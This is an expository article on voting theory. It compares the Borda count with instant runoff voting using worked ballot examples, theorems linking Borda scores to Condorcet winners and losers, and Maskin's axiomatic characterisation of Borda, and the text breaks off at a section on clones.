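# Judging Ranked-Choice Winners by the Borda Count, and How Well It Tracks Social Utility

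## The Borda count, instant runoff voting and the meaning of a weak winner

The Borda count scores candidates from ranked ballots. Each ballot gives more points to the candidates ranked nearer the top, and a candidate's score is the total from all ballots. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician, though Nicholas of Cusa had proposed it in the fifteenth century. Few governments use it in elections, but Slovenia fills two seats in its National Assembly this way. Fox and Bruyns (2025) write in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data* that American political elections have never used it, but that Americans know versions of it from sports rankings and baseball's most valuable player award.

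Researchers also calculate Borda scores for elections held under other rules, and treat the scores as a sign of which candidates were strong and which were weak. They have done this for instant runoff voting (IRV), which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, transfers those ballots, and repeats. Americans usually mean IRV when they say "ranked-choice voting". Ballotpedia's *Ranked choice voting* treats the two terms as synonyms in general use, but notes that "instant runoff" more precisely describes the count for a single winner. *The 2026 elections and ranked choice voting* (2026), from the advocacy group FairVote, lists 17 American cities, counties and states that use ranked-choice voting in 2026, including Alaska and Maine, which use it statewide. In November 2026 Alaskans voted for the second time in two years on whether to repeal it, and kept it by 53.52% to 46.48%,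 according to the unofficial results in Percival's *Alaska voters reject ranked-choice repeal after chaotic election* (2026).

Critics of any voting rule often say that it lets weak candidates win. Borda said this of plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, quote his 1784 remark about two athletes who tire each other out and "are beaten by a third who is actually weakest of all". In Borda's example, 21 voters choose among three candidates. Eight voters rank the plurality winner first, and the other 13 rank that candidate last. Whether IRV can also elect the weakest candidate depends heavily on the definition of "weakest".

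### One election, counted two ways

A small example from McCune and Wilson (2026), in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, is enough to show the problem. Nineteen voters rank three candidates:

| Number of voters | 6 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C | C |
| Second choice | B | C | A | B |
| Third choice | C | A | B | A |

IRV counts ballots in rounds, as the Alaska Division of Elections' *Ranked Choice Voting Counting Guide* (2021) explains to voters. Officials first count only the first choices, and a candidate with more than half of them wins. Otherwise, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out and each of that candidate's ballots moves to the voter's next choice. In the example, A starts with 6 votes, B with 8 and C with 5, so C drops out. Four of C's ballots go to A and one goes to B, so A wins by 10 to 9.

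In a Borda count with m candidates, each ballot gives m−1 points to its first choice, m−2 to its second, and so on down to 0 for its last. With three candidates, the points are 2, 1 and 0. A gets 6 × 2 points from first places and 4 × 1 from second places, for a total of 16. B gets 8 × 2 + 7 × 1 = 23, and C gets 5 × 2 + 8 × 1 = 18. So B is the Borda winner, and A, the IRV winner, is the Borda loser.

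The two counts give different results because they use different parts of the ballots. The eight voters who ranked B first ranked A last, while the six who ranked A first ranked B second. The Borda scores include these lower rankings, but the IRV count does not, because those 14 ballots stay with their first choice to the end.

The same ballots also show how each pair of candidates would fare head to head. A beats B by 10 to 9, B beats C by 14 to 5, and C beats A by 13 to 6, so the majorities form a cycle. This electorate has no Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every other head to head, and no Condorcet loser, one who loses to every other. Both terms are named after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary and rival.

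A candidate's Borda score also equals the total number of votes it receives in its head-to-head contests, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* explains. A's 16 points are its 10 votes against B plus its 6 against C. B's 23 are 9 against A plus 14 against C, and C's 18 are 13 against A plus 5 against B. Every candidate in the circle wins once and loses once, so the sizes of the wins and losses decide the Borda order. A comes last because it won by one vote and lost by seven.

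Cycles are rare. McCune and Wilson find a Condorcet winner in more than 99% of both their simulated and their real elections. The 19-voter profile is useful because it shows many problems at once, but it is not a typical election.

Voters often leave candidates off their ballots. The Alaska Division of Elections, for example, tells voters that they may rank as many or as few candidates as they like. Under IRV, a ballot stops counting once none of its ranked candidates remain, but the Borda score needs a convention for the candidates a voter left blank. For a three-candidate ballot with only one name (a bullet vote), McCune and Wilson try giving each unlisted candidate 1 point, 0 points, or the average of half a point. The choice can change which candidate is the Borda loser. In a 2021 race for a Minneapolis council seat, the last three candidates formed a cycle like the one above, and each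 of them is the Borda loser under one of the conventions. The IRV winner, Robin Worlobah, is the Borda loser when unlisted candidates get 0 points.

### Rule and yardstick

The Borda count can serve as a voting rule, under which B wins because B has the most points. It can also serve as a standard for judging a result that another rule produced, as when someone calls A a poor winner because A has the fewest points. One can accept either use and reject the other. For instance, a city might think Borda elections are too easy to manipulate but still find Borda scores informative after an election held under another rule.

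In *Optimal Voting*, Armstrong and Mattei (2026) distinguish two broad ways of judging a voting rule. One is to ask which principles, or axioms, the rule satisfies for every possible set of ballots, such as the requirement that a Condorcet winner always be elected when there is one. The other is to pick a quantity that elections ought to make large and measure how much of it the rule delivers. The most familiar is social utility, the total benefit voters would get from a candidate's election. Nash welfare instead multiplies the voters' benefits together, which rewards candidates who are fairly good for everyone, and egalitarian welfare counts only the benefit to the voter who gains least. Armstrong and Mattei regard these as measures of different aspects of quality, more or less suitable in different settings.

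Ranked ballots do not reveal social utility, as the 19-voter example shows. Suppose every voter gets 10 units of benefit if their first choice wins and 0 if their last choice does. If everyone values their second choice at 5, the totals are 80 for A, 115 for B and 90 for C. These are five times the Borda scores, and A is the worst winner. Now suppose the ballots are the same, but the four voters who rank C, A, B value A at 9, while everyone else values their second choice at 1. The totals become 96 for A, 87 for B and 58 for C, so A is the best winner.

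For this reason McCune and Wilson measure social utility only in simulations, where they know more than the rankings. They place voters and candidates at points in space and assume that a candidate gives a voter less utility the farther apart the two are. The candidate with the largest total distance from the voters has the lowest social utility. With real ballots, they can use only the candidates' positions on the ballot.

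### Six definitions of the weakest candidate

McCune and Wilson discuss six definitions of weakness, and in the 19-voter election these do not agree:

| The weakest candidate is the one with... | In the 19-voter election | Can IRV elect this candidate? |
|---|---|---|
| the fewest first places | C (5) | No |
| a loss in every head-to-head contest (Condorcet loser) | nobody | No, if officials break ties one candidate at a time |
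| the lowest Borda score (Borda loser) | A (16) | Yes |
| the last position in a Bucklin count (Bucklin loser) | A (10) | Yes |
| the most last places | A (9) | Yes |
| the lowest social utility | unknown from the rankings | Yes |

*Candidate Moderation under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (2026) describes Bucklin voting, which several American cities used in the early twentieth century, as a count in rounds. The first round counts only first places. If nobody has a majority, the second round adds the second places at full weight, and so on until at least one candidate reaches a majority. The candidate with the highest sum then wins. In the example, the sums after two rounds are 10 for A, 15 for B and 13 for C. McCune and Wilson include the Bucklin loser to stand in for the candidate the fewest voters would approve of, since ranked ballots do not record approval directly.

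IRV's two guarantees follow from the way it counts. If no candidate has an outright majority, the one with the fewest first places leaves in the first round. A Condorcet loser may survive longer than that, but to win the candidate must eventually face one last opponent, and that final round is a head-to-head contest, which a Condorcet loser by definition loses. (An outright majority of first places is no escape either, since a candidate with one beats everybody.)

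McCune and Wilson note that ties need care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines IRV so that all candidates tied for the fewest first places are eliminated together. If four voters put A first, three rank B, C, A and three rank C, B, A, this definition eliminates both B and C, and A wins despite losing to each of them head to head by 6 to 4. The Alaska Division of Elections says that Alaska settles such ties by lot, so only one of B and C would be eliminated and the other would then beat A.

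No such guarantee applies to last places. A candidate can win a majority of first places and still have the most last places. In an election with ten voters, for example, six might put A first and split evenly over whether B or C is worst, while the other four put A last. A would then have four last places, and B and C would have three each. Few people would call A the weakest candidate, which is a reason for caution about using last places as a measure of weakness.

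IRV does better in one important setting, when voters have single-peaked preferences. This means that they all agree on a left-to-right order of the candidates, and each voter likes candidates less the further they are from that voter's favourite position. McCune and Wilson prove that with three candidates, complete ballots and single-peaked preferences, IRV never elects the candidate with the most last places. The middle candidate is nobody's last choice, so all the last places go to the two outer candidates, and whichever has more of them has a majority. A candidate whom a majority ranks last is a Condorcet loser, which IRV never elects. A similar argument shows that the Bucklin loser cannot win either. The result does not apply to the 19 voters, because each of the three candidates is somebody's last choice. IRV can elect a Borda loser even when preferences are single-peaked.

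The definitions can also conflict when there is no cycle. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy with four candidates and 21 voters, A is the Condorcet loser, losing all three head-to-head contests by 13 to 8, but has 24 Borda points to D's 20. D beats A even though nobody ranks D first and everybody prefers B to D. Which of the two is weaker depends on whether losing a contest matters more than the size of the loss.

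Many voting rules involve a choice of this kind. In each round, IRV eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, while the Coombs rule, which the encyclopedia also describes, eliminates the one with the most last places. With the 19 voters, Coombs would eliminate A in the first round, and B would then beat C by 14 to 5.

### The case for using the Borda score

McCune and Wilson include the Borda loser among their weak candidates because a low Borda score means that a candidate ranks poorly across the ballots as a whole, and scholars often treat the score as a measure of a candidate's strength or "representativeness". They call the Borda loser perhaps the most intuitive notion of weakness after the Condorcet loser. Since IRV cannot elect a Condorcet loser, the Borda loser is a natural one to examine next. They find that IRV elects one only rarely outside highly polarised electorates.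 They do not claim that any of their definitions is definitive, and they point out that even a Condorcet winner can have the lowest social utility.

That is largely an appeal to custom, and the custom extends well beyond the debate over IRV. Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, studied how much harm a voter does by casting an insincere ballot, so they needed to measure how good each outcome was. One of their measures, "Borda welfare", is the winner's Borda score as a percentage of the score that a unanimous first choice would get. On that scale, A scores about 42 in the 19-voter election, C about 47 and B about 61.

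Ianovski and colleagues tie the measure to the utilitarian idea of choosing the candidate with the best average rank. But average rank differs from average benefit, as the two sets of totals for A showed, and the word "welfare" makes them easy to confuse. Their two alternative measures are also based on ranks. "Rawls welfare" is the number of Borda points the winner gets from the voter who ranks it lowest, and "Nash welfare" is the product of the points it gets from each voter. Both are 0 for all three candidates in the 19-voter election, because each candidate is last on at least one ballot.

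This measure is also somewhat circular, as the paper acknowledges, because the Borda rule maximises Borda welfare by definition when voters are sincere. That does little harm to a study that compares outcomes with and without a manipulator. It would be a serious flaw in a comparison of IRV with the Borda rule, because the Borda rule could never lose if outcomes were scored in Borda points.

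## Theorems linking the Borda score to head-to-head contests

Borda scores and head-to-head majorities are calculated from the same votes, so a candidate who beats every rival always scores above the average, and one who loses to every rival always scores below it. Both results can be proved with arithmetic alone, and they are a better reason than custom for treating a low Borda score as a warning sign.

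### From ballot positions to head-to-head votes

Take one ballot that ranks m candidates. The candidate in place r gets m−r points, and there are exactly m−r candidates below it. So a candidate gets one point for each rival the voter likes less. Adding up all the ballots gives the number of voters who prefer the candidate to its first rival, plus the number who prefer it to its second rival, and so on. If v(A,B) is the number of voters who rank A above B, then:

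Borda score of A = v(A,B) + v(A,C) + v(A,D) + …

Borda worked this out for three candidates in *On elections by ballot* and thought it was obvious for more than three. About a century later, the Melbourne mathematician E. J. Nanson gave the general proof in *Methods of election* (1883).

With n voters, a candidate has m−1 head-to-head contests with n votes in each, so its score can be at most n(m−1). Dividing the score by this maximum gives the candidate's share of the votes it could have won. This share is also the probability that a randomly chosen voter prefers the candidate to a randomly chosen rival. In the 19-voter election, A's share is 16/38, or 42%. Ianovski and colleagues call this percentage "Borda welfare", but reading it as a probability requires no assumption about how much anyone benefits.

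### Why a Condorcet winner scores above average

Each ballot awards 0 + 1 + … + (m−1) = m(m−1)/2 points. With n voters and m candidates, the average score per candidate is therefore n(m−1)/2, half the maximum.

A Condorcet winner gets more than n/2 votes in each of its m−1 contests, so its Borda score, the total of those votes, is more than the average score of n(m−1)/2. A Condorcet loser gets fewer than n/2 votes in each contest, so its score is below the average. The lowest score in an election is never above the average and the highest is never below it, so a Condorcet winner is never the Borda loser, and a Condorcet loser is never the Borda winner. McCune and Wilson note that, with incomplete ballots, a Condorcet winner still cannot be the Borda loser if unlisted candidates get the average of the leftover points.

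Nanson's proof for three candidates, in the *Method Proposed* section of his paper, also shows that a candidate's Borda score equals the average score plus half the candidate's net margin across the two head-to-head contests, with losses counted as negative. In the 19-voter election, the average is 19. A won by 1 vote and lost by 7, a net margin of −6, so A's score is 19 − 3 = 16. B lost by 1 and won by 9, a net margin of 8, so B's score is 19 + 4 = 23. A Condorcet winner's margins are all positive, so its score is always above the average. A candidate who wins one contest and loses the other can score above or below it.

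The theorem also implies that any candidate with a below-average score must have lost at least one head-to-head contest. Suppose that IRV elects the Borda loser in a three-candidate election with complete ballots and no ties. The winner cannot be a Condorcet winner, by the theorem, and cannot be a Condorcet loser, because IRV never elects one. So the winner beats one rival and loses to the other. The winner beat the opponent in the final round, so IRV had already eliminated the rival who would have won head-to-head. In the 19-voter election this was C, whom 13 voters preferred to A. Whenever IRV elects the Borda loser in such a three-candidate election, then, critics can also make the more concrete complaint that a majority preferred a particular eliminated candidate to the winner. In McCune and Wilson's simulations, that candidate tends to be a centrist Condorcet winner with few first places,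 an outcome that researchers call a "center squeeze".

The Borda rule does not always elect a Condorcet winner, and can even pass over a candidate whom a majority ranks first. In *Global Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives, State-Salient Decision Rules*, Lahiri (2023) separates the requirement to always choose a Condorcet winner from the requirement to never choose a Condorcet loser, and finds that the Borda rule meets only the second. Plurality voting meets neither requirement.

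### Borda's 21 voters

Borda's example of the two tired athletes shows the theorem at work. In Doi and Nakamura's version, the ballots are:

| Number of voters | 8 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | B | C |
| Second choice | B | C | B |
| Third choice | C | A | A |

Plurality voting elects A, with 8 first places. But 13 of the 21 voters prefer B to A, and the same 13 prefer C to A, so A is the Condorcet loser. In a Borda count A gets 8 × 2 = 16 points, B gets 8 × 1 + 7 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 28, and C gets 7 × 1 + 6 × 2 = 19. A comes last, below the average of 21.

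The ballots in Borda's memoir were slightly different. Only one of A's eight supporters put B second, and the other seven put C second. A still has 8 first places and 13 last places, and so still scores 16, but B now gets 21 and C wins with 26. A would also have lost under IRV. IRV would have eliminated C first, because C had only six first places, and then elected B by 13 to 8, even though 13 of the 21 voters prefer C to B. Both methods guarantee that a Condorcet loser will not win. The Borda count also guarantees that a Condorcet winner will not finish last, whereas IRV can eliminate one in the first round.

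### Why other scoring rules lack these guarantees

The Borda count is one of many scoring rules, which give fixed points for each position on the ballot. With three candidates, one can set first place at 1 point and last place at 0, so the rules differ only in the value of second place. That value is 0 under plurality voting and 0.5 under the Borda rule. At 1, the rule elects the candidate with the fewest last-place votes.

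Doi and Nakamura credit two papers with showing that 0.5 is special, as are equal steps with any larger number of candidates. J. H. Smith stated in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate* (1973) that Borda is the only scoring rule under which a Condorcet winner never finishes last. Fishburn and Gehrlein stated in *Borda's rule, positional voting, and Condorcet's simple majority principle* (1976) that it is the only one that never elects a Condorcet loser.

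The rule can go wrong if second place is worth more or less than 0.5. If it is worth more, candidates who are usually second get too many points. Suppose 10 voters rank Y, X, Z, another 10 rank Z, X, Y, and one ranks Y, Z, X. X loses head-to-head to both Y and Z by 11 to 10. But if second place is worth 0.6, X wins with 12 points to Y's 11 and Z's 10.6.

If second place is worth less than 0.5, the rule overrates candidates who are usually ranked first or last. Suppose 20 voters put X first and 21 put X last, and each group splits as evenly as possible between Y and Z. X again loses both head-to-head contests, 21 to 20. If second place is worth 0.4, X gets 20 points and neither Y nor Z gets more than 19, so X wins. At exactly 0.5, these effects cancel out, and X loses in both examples.

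The uniqueness result depends on which losers a rule has to avoid. A "majority loser" is a candidate whom more than half the voters rank last, like A in Borda's example. Every majority loser is a Condorcet loser, but many Condorcet losers are ranked last by far fewer voters. *How should we score athletes and candidates* (2019) finds that a family of scoring rules, including Borda's, never puts a majority loser first. With three candidates, a scoring rule has this property if second place is worth at least half as much as first. Borda's example is therefore a strong argument against plurality voting, but singling out his own rule takes the broader requirement of avoiding Condorcet losers.

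### Being close to Borda

It would be natural to think that a rule close to Borda's must be safer than one further away. On average this is true. Doi and Nakamura reproduce probabilities that Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes calculated in 2000 for three candidates and 101 voters. They show how often each scoring rule elects the Condorcet loser when there is one:

| Value of second place | Probability of electing the Condorcet loser |
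|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 4.7% |
| 0.1 | 2.4% |
| 0.2 | 1.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.5% |
| 0.4 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 (Borda) | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.5% |
| 0.8 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% |
| 1 | 4.5% |

Doi and Nakamura use a stricter standard than a low average. They say that rule A dominates rule B if B elects a Condorcet loser on every set of ballots where A does, and also on some sets where A does not. Someone who cared only about avoiding Condorcet losers would then never have a reason to choose B.

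The Borda rule dominates every other scoring rule, because it never elects a Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura's new result is that no other scoring rule, however close to Borda, dominates any rule. A larger version of the 21-voter election above shows how this can happen. Let 1,000 voters rank Y, X, Z, another 1,000 rank Z, X, Y, and one rank Y, Z, X. A rule that values second place at 0.501 gives X 1,002 points and Y 1,001, so it elects X, the Condorcet loser. Plurality voting, though a much worse rule on average, elects Y, the Condorcet winner.

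Their proof constructs such an election for every pair of rules, including pairs on the same side of 0.5. It starts with three candidates and adds more. For most pairs of rules, it adds a fourth candidate, W, by first placing W at the bottom of every ballot. X would then beat W and no longer be a Condorcet loser. Doi and Nakamura therefore add ballots on which X, Y and Z appear equally often in every order, with W placed third, second or first. These ballots do not favour any of the original three over the others, but they bring W level with X. One more voter, who ranks X last, then makes X lose to everyone.

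The two findings are compatible. Given the 0.1% figure, a rule near Borda's may be enough for a city that wants Condorcet losers to win only rarely, provided that its voters resemble those in the calculation. The Borda count is the only scoring rule that guarantees they never win.

### Elimination rules that use Borda scores

A Condorcet winner's Borda score is always above average, so one can use Borda scores to eliminate candidates without eliminating a Condorcet winner. In the 1880s, Nanson proposed removing every candidate whose score is not above the average, recalculating the scores among those who remain, and repeating until one is left. A Condorcet winner survives every round because it still beats each remaining candidate, and a Condorcet loser is eliminated in the first round.

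Nanson also proved a more general result in the paper's section *Cases of More than Three Candidates*. Suppose the candidates fall into two groups, and a majority prefers each member of the first group to each member of the second. Members of the first group average half the votes in contests with each other, because the two members in each contest split its votes. They get more than half in contests against the second group. The first group's average score is therefore above the overall average, so Nanson's rule cannot remove all of its members, and the winner must come from that group. The Borda rule does not guarantee this, because a member of the second group can still have the highest score.

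Baldwin (1926), in *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election*, describes a variant that the University of Melbourne had adopted for its own elections, which removes only the lowest scorer each time. Scrutineers fill in a table of head-to-head votes, add up each column, and cross out the column and row of the candidate with the lowest sum. They then add up the columns again, without going back to the ballots. At the first elections under this system, in December 1925, about 12 scrutineers needed some 13 hours to deal with 2,238 ballots, and spent a third of that time opening envelopes and checking names.

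Nanson's and Baldwin's rules can disagree when majorities form a cycle. If 7 voters rank X, Y, Z, 4 rank Y, Z, X and 6 rank Z, X, Y, the Borda scores of X, Y and Z are 20, 15 and 16, and the average is 17. Nanson's rule removes both Y and Z because they score below the average, so X wins. Baldwin's rule removes only Y, the lowest scorer, and Z then beats X by 10 to 7.

In Baldwin's view, a ballot shows only which candidate in each pair the voter prefers, and the column sums add up these preferences. He insisted that the system does not award marks to candidates. It helps to understand the theorems this way too. Borda introduced his points as degrees of merit, with equal steps between neighbouring places. A critic can reasonably doubt that the steps are equal, but the theorems hold even if they are not.

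The idea returned after Alaska's August 2022 special election for the US House. In *Total Vote Runoff*, Foley (2023) proposes a method that came from his correspondence with the economist Eric Maskin. Total Vote Runoff works like IRV, except that it eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score instead of the one with the fewest first-place votes. Foley calls the score "total votes" because he expects most Americans to find "Borda score" arcane.

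The Alaskan candidates were the Democrat Mary Peltola and two Republicans, Nick Begich and Sarah Palin. Among voters who expressed a preference, Begich beat Palin by 61.4% to 38.6% and Peltola by 52.5% to 47.5%. But he had the fewest first choices, so IRV eliminated him, and Peltola then beat Palin. Foley and Maskin (2025), in *Condorcet Voting*, calculate Borda scores from rounded percentages of the ballots. A first choice is worth 2 points, a second 1 and a third 0, and if a ballot names only one candidate, the other two get half a point each. Begich gets 111.5 points per 100 voters, Peltola 100.5 and Palin 88. Total Vote Runoff would have eliminated Palin, who had the lowest score, and Begich would then have beaten Peltola.

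Foley notes that the procedure differs from Baldwin's in that it stops as soon as a candidate has a majority of first places. With complete ballots this does not change the winner, because such a candidate beats everyone still in the race and Baldwin's rule would elect them too. Foley and Maskin treat the two as the same method.

Foley and Maskin now prefer a different method, because voters can manipulate Borda scores. Suppose that 12% of Alaska's voters, all of whom sincerely ranked Peltola, Begich, Palin, had moved Begich to last place. Begich's score would fall to 99.5, with Palin on 100 and Peltola on 100.5. Foley and Maskin use this case to show that Peltola's supporters could have defeated Begich in a Borda count. The same tactic would work against Total Vote Runoff, which would eliminate Begich for having the lowest score, and Peltola would then beat Palin. This does not contradict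 the theorem, which applies to the ballots cast, even if some are insincere. On those ballots, Palin would beat Begich, so he would no longer be the Condorcet winner.

### How much a low score proves

Even with sincere ballots, the theorems rule out only a Condorcet winner with the lowest Borda score and a Condorcet loser with the highest. Most candidates are neither, and their scores depend on the size of each win and loss. In the 19-voter election, the Borda loser, A, beats the Borda winner, B, head to head, and the theorems do not show which is the better choice.

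A Condorcet loser also does not always have the lowest Borda score, as in the encyclopedia's four-candidate example, and Condorcet gave an example in which the Borda winner is not the Condorcet winner. A low score is therefore a good reason to check who beat the candidate head-to-head and by how much, but it does not establish that every other candidate would have been better.

The theorems also don't account for how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another. With only two candidates, the Borda count is the same as a majority vote. Suppose 51 voters would each gain 1 unit of benefit from X's election, and 49 would each gain 10 from Y's. X is then the Borda and Condorcet winner, and Y is the Borda and Condorcet loser, but electing Y would produce 490 units of benefit and electing X only 51.

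## Axioms on irrelevant candidates and strength of preference

A ranked ballot cannot show whether a voter would gain 1 unit of benefit or 10 from having X instead of Y, only how many candidates the voter placed between them. In a Borda count, each of those candidates adds a point to the gap between their scores. Economists disagree about whether these points are useful evidence of how strongly the voter feels or an error from counting candidates who should not matter.

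### Arrow's independence condition

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, no procedure for turning individual rankings into one ranking for society can meet all of a short list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets these out. Most are hard to object to. The procedure must accept any rankings voters might have, rank x above y when every voter does, and not follow one voter whatever the others want. The controversial condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), under which society's order of x and y may depend only on how each voter orders x and y.

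IIA applies to any two sets of ballots that the same voters might cast for the same candidates. If no voter changes the order of x and y from one set to the other, society's order of x and y must also stay the same, even if voters completely change their minds about z. Head-to-head majorities satisfy IIA, but they can form a cycle instead of a ranking.

Arrow deliberately left out strength of preference. He saw no meaningful way to say how much one person must prefer x to y in order to outweigh someone who prefers y to x, so his procedures use only the order of each person's preferences.

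A common argument for IIA is that it prevents spoilers. Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, gives an example inspired by the 2016 Republican primaries. Suppose 40% of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third, 25% rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump, and 35% rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio. Plurality voting elects Trump with 40%, although 60% prefer Kasich to Trump. If the 25% move Rubio from first place to last, Kasich gets 60% of the first-place votes and wins. But no voter has changed the order of Trump and Kasich, so a procedure that satisfies IIA must order those two the same way both times. Any reasonable procedure puts Kasich ahead of Trump once Rubio is last on every ballot, so one that also satisfies IIA must put Kasich ahead on the original ballots too.

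### How a third candidate changes the Borda order

In a Borda count, Kasich leads Trump by 20 points per 100 voters in both versions. The Borda count still violates IIA, as another pair of Maskin's examples shows. The scores here are per 100 voters, with 2, 1 and 0 points:

| | z between x and y for some voters | z last for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of voters | x, z, y | x, y, z |
| 55% of voters | y, x, z | y, x, z |
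| Score of x | 145 | 145 |
| Score of y | 110 | 155 |
| Score of z | 45 | 0 |

Throughout, 45% of voters prefer x to y and 55% prefer y to x. The only change is that the 45% lower their opinion of z, yet the Borda winner changes from x to y.

When z is in between, the Borda count also fails to elect the majority's favourite. Candidate y has 55% of the first places and beats each rival head to head, so y wins under IRV in both columns. Someone who judged IRV by Borda scores would say that it elected the best candidate in only one of the two columns.

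Barberà and Bossert (2025) show in *A Characterization of Black's Voting Rule* how third candidates affect the Borda comparison of x and y. Each voter who prefers x to y gives x one point, plus one for every candidate ranked between them. If the 45 voters who prefer x rank z between x and y, they give x 2 points each while the other 55 give y 1 each, so x leads 90 to 55. If they rank z last, every voter gives 1 point and y leads 55 to 45. When two candidates are adjacent on every ballot, as Trump and Kasich are, the Borda count ranks them as the majority does.

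### Maskin's argument about strength of preference

Maskin thinks IIA is stricter than necessary. In his example, z is nobody's first choice, so z takes no first-place votes from y and the argument about vote splitting does not apply. He also thinks z's position is informative, because a voter who ranks x, z, y probably sees a bigger difference between x and y than a voter who ranks x, y, z.

To prove this, he imagines an observer who cannot tell the candidates apart in advance. Formally, he assumes that the utilities are exchangeable, meaning any combination of utilities is just as likely if the candidates swap names. For instance, a voter is as likely to get 10 from x, 6 from y and 0 from z as to get 10 from x, 0 from y and 6 from z.

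Now take a voter who prefers x to y, and suppose that the voter's three utilities are 10, 6 and 0 in some order. There are three possibilities:

- If the ranking is x, z, y, the gap between x and y is 10.
- If it is x, y, z, the gap is 4.
- If it is z, x, y, the gap is 6.

Exchangeability makes the three rankings equally likely for these utilities. The same comparison works for any three utilities, because the highest and lowest are always farther apart than either is from the middle one. So the expected gap between x and y, averaged over all such trios, is larger when z is between them.

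The proof does not show how much larger the highest-to-lowest gap is than the two smaller gaps. It is the sum of those gaps, so it is twice as large as each of them only if they are equal on average. Exchangeability does not guarantee that, although some distributions of utility do. Maskin notes that the observer cannot compare the two smaller gaps without knowing more about the distribution.

In his example, this leaves some room for doubt about x. Suppose all voters' utilities come from the same distribution. For the 45 voters who prefer x, the utility difference between x and y is the full gap between first and third place, while for the 55 who prefer y it is only the gap between first and second. Candidate x then has the higher expected total utility unless the average gap between first and second is more than 4.5 times the average gap between second and third. The Borda verdict is probably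 right under those assumptions, but exchangeability alone doesn't guarantee it.

### The theorem

Maskin's replacement for IIA is modified independence of irrelevant alternatives (MIIA). It requires society's order of x and y to be the same under two sets of ballots if each voter keeps the same order of x and y, and the same number of candidates between them, from one set to the other. The mathematician Donald Saari had earlier proposed essentially the same condition, under the name "intensity of irrelevant alternatives", but for a different reason. As the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Arrow impossibility theorem* summarises it, a procedure that satisfies IIA treats each pair of candidates separately, so it cannot use the fact that each voter's preferences form a consistent ranking.

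MIIA still rules out plurality voting, because no voter in the Republican example ranks Rubio between Trump and Kasich. It also rules out IRV, as the same example shows with different shares: 40% rank Trump > Kasich > Rubio, 35% rank Rubio > Kasich > Trump, and 25% rank Kasich > Trump > Rubio. IRV eliminates Kasich and elects Trump. If the 35% move Rubio to last place, Kasich wins with a 60% majority.

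Maskin proved that the Borda count is the only method of ranking candidates that satisfies MIIA and several other conditions. The method must accept all possible rankings, treat all voters alike (anonymity) and treat all candidates alike (neutrality). If every voter ranks either x or y first, raising x relative to y on some ballots must never hurt x against y, and must break a tie between them in x's favour. If several groups of voters each produce the same complete ranking without ties, its top candidate must also come first when the groups vote together (ranking consistency). Maskin also assumes continuity, roughly that one candidate cannot overtake another without passing through a tie.

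Maskin notes that IRV satisfies all of these conditions except MIIA, so someone who accepts the others and still prefers IRV has to reject MIIA. He limits the condition about raising x to elections in which everyone ranks x or y first, because he wants nearly every rule to meet it. Without that limit, IRV would fail this condition too, since a candidate can sometimes lose an IRV election by gaining support.

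The theorem derives Borda's equal steps from symmetry, since exchangeability does not show that a two-place gap is worth twice a one-place gap. Suppose a third of voters rank x, y, z, a third rank y, z, x and a third rank z, x, y. The candidates are in identical positions, so anonymity and neutrality require a tie. Two thirds of the voters put x one place above y, and the other third put y two places above x. One voter with a two-place gap must therefore balance two voters with a one-place gap. MIIA extends this balance to all other ballots with the same gaps, and the remaining conditions extend the argument to every election. Maskin points out that none of his conditions directly compares one voter's strength of preference with another's. The theorem is thus a good argument for Borda if one wants a rule with these symmetries, but it is not evidence that voters' utilities have equal steps.

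*Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (Gendler 2024) constructs other rules for three candidates that satisfy MIIA, anonymity, neutrality and several further conditions, so Maskin does need ranking consistency in that case. One of these rules, which Maskin quotes, splits the Borda lead of x over y into two parts and multiplies them by slightly different numbers, so it can disagree with Borda only when the race is close. For four or more candidates, *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (Gendler 2025) proves that only the Borda count satisfies MIIA, anonymity, neutrality and respect for unanimous preferences, provided that the rule must accept all rankings. This result requires neither ranking consistency nor continuity, and it covers finite electorates as well as the infinite population that Maskin's proof assumes.

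An older characterisation does not use strength of preference. H. P. Young proved in 1974 that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies neutrality, faithfulness, consistency and cancellation. *Iterative Elimination of Borda Losers* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) restates these conditions for complete rankings. Faithfulness means that if there is only one voter, the result is that voter's ranking. Consistency means that if two separate electorates both put x above y, the combined electorate must do so too. Cancellation means that if every head-to-head contest is a tie, all the candidates tie.

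As Maskin reports, Young showed in 1975 that only scoring rules satisfy consistency, anonymity and neutrality. Adding cancellation leaves only the Borda count. Suppose one voter ranks x, y, z and another ranks z, y, x. Every head-to-head contest is tied at one vote each, so cancellation requires all three candidates to tie. If first place is worth 1 point and last place 0, x and z get 1 point each and y gets twice the value of second place, so second place must be worth 0.5. But Goto and Nakada cite a 1978 proof by Young and Levenglick that no consistent rule always elects the Condorcet winner.

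### Clones

Maskin's argument about strength of preference depends on an observer who knows nothing about the candidates, which is a problem when some candidates are obviously alike. Researchers call two candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to each other.

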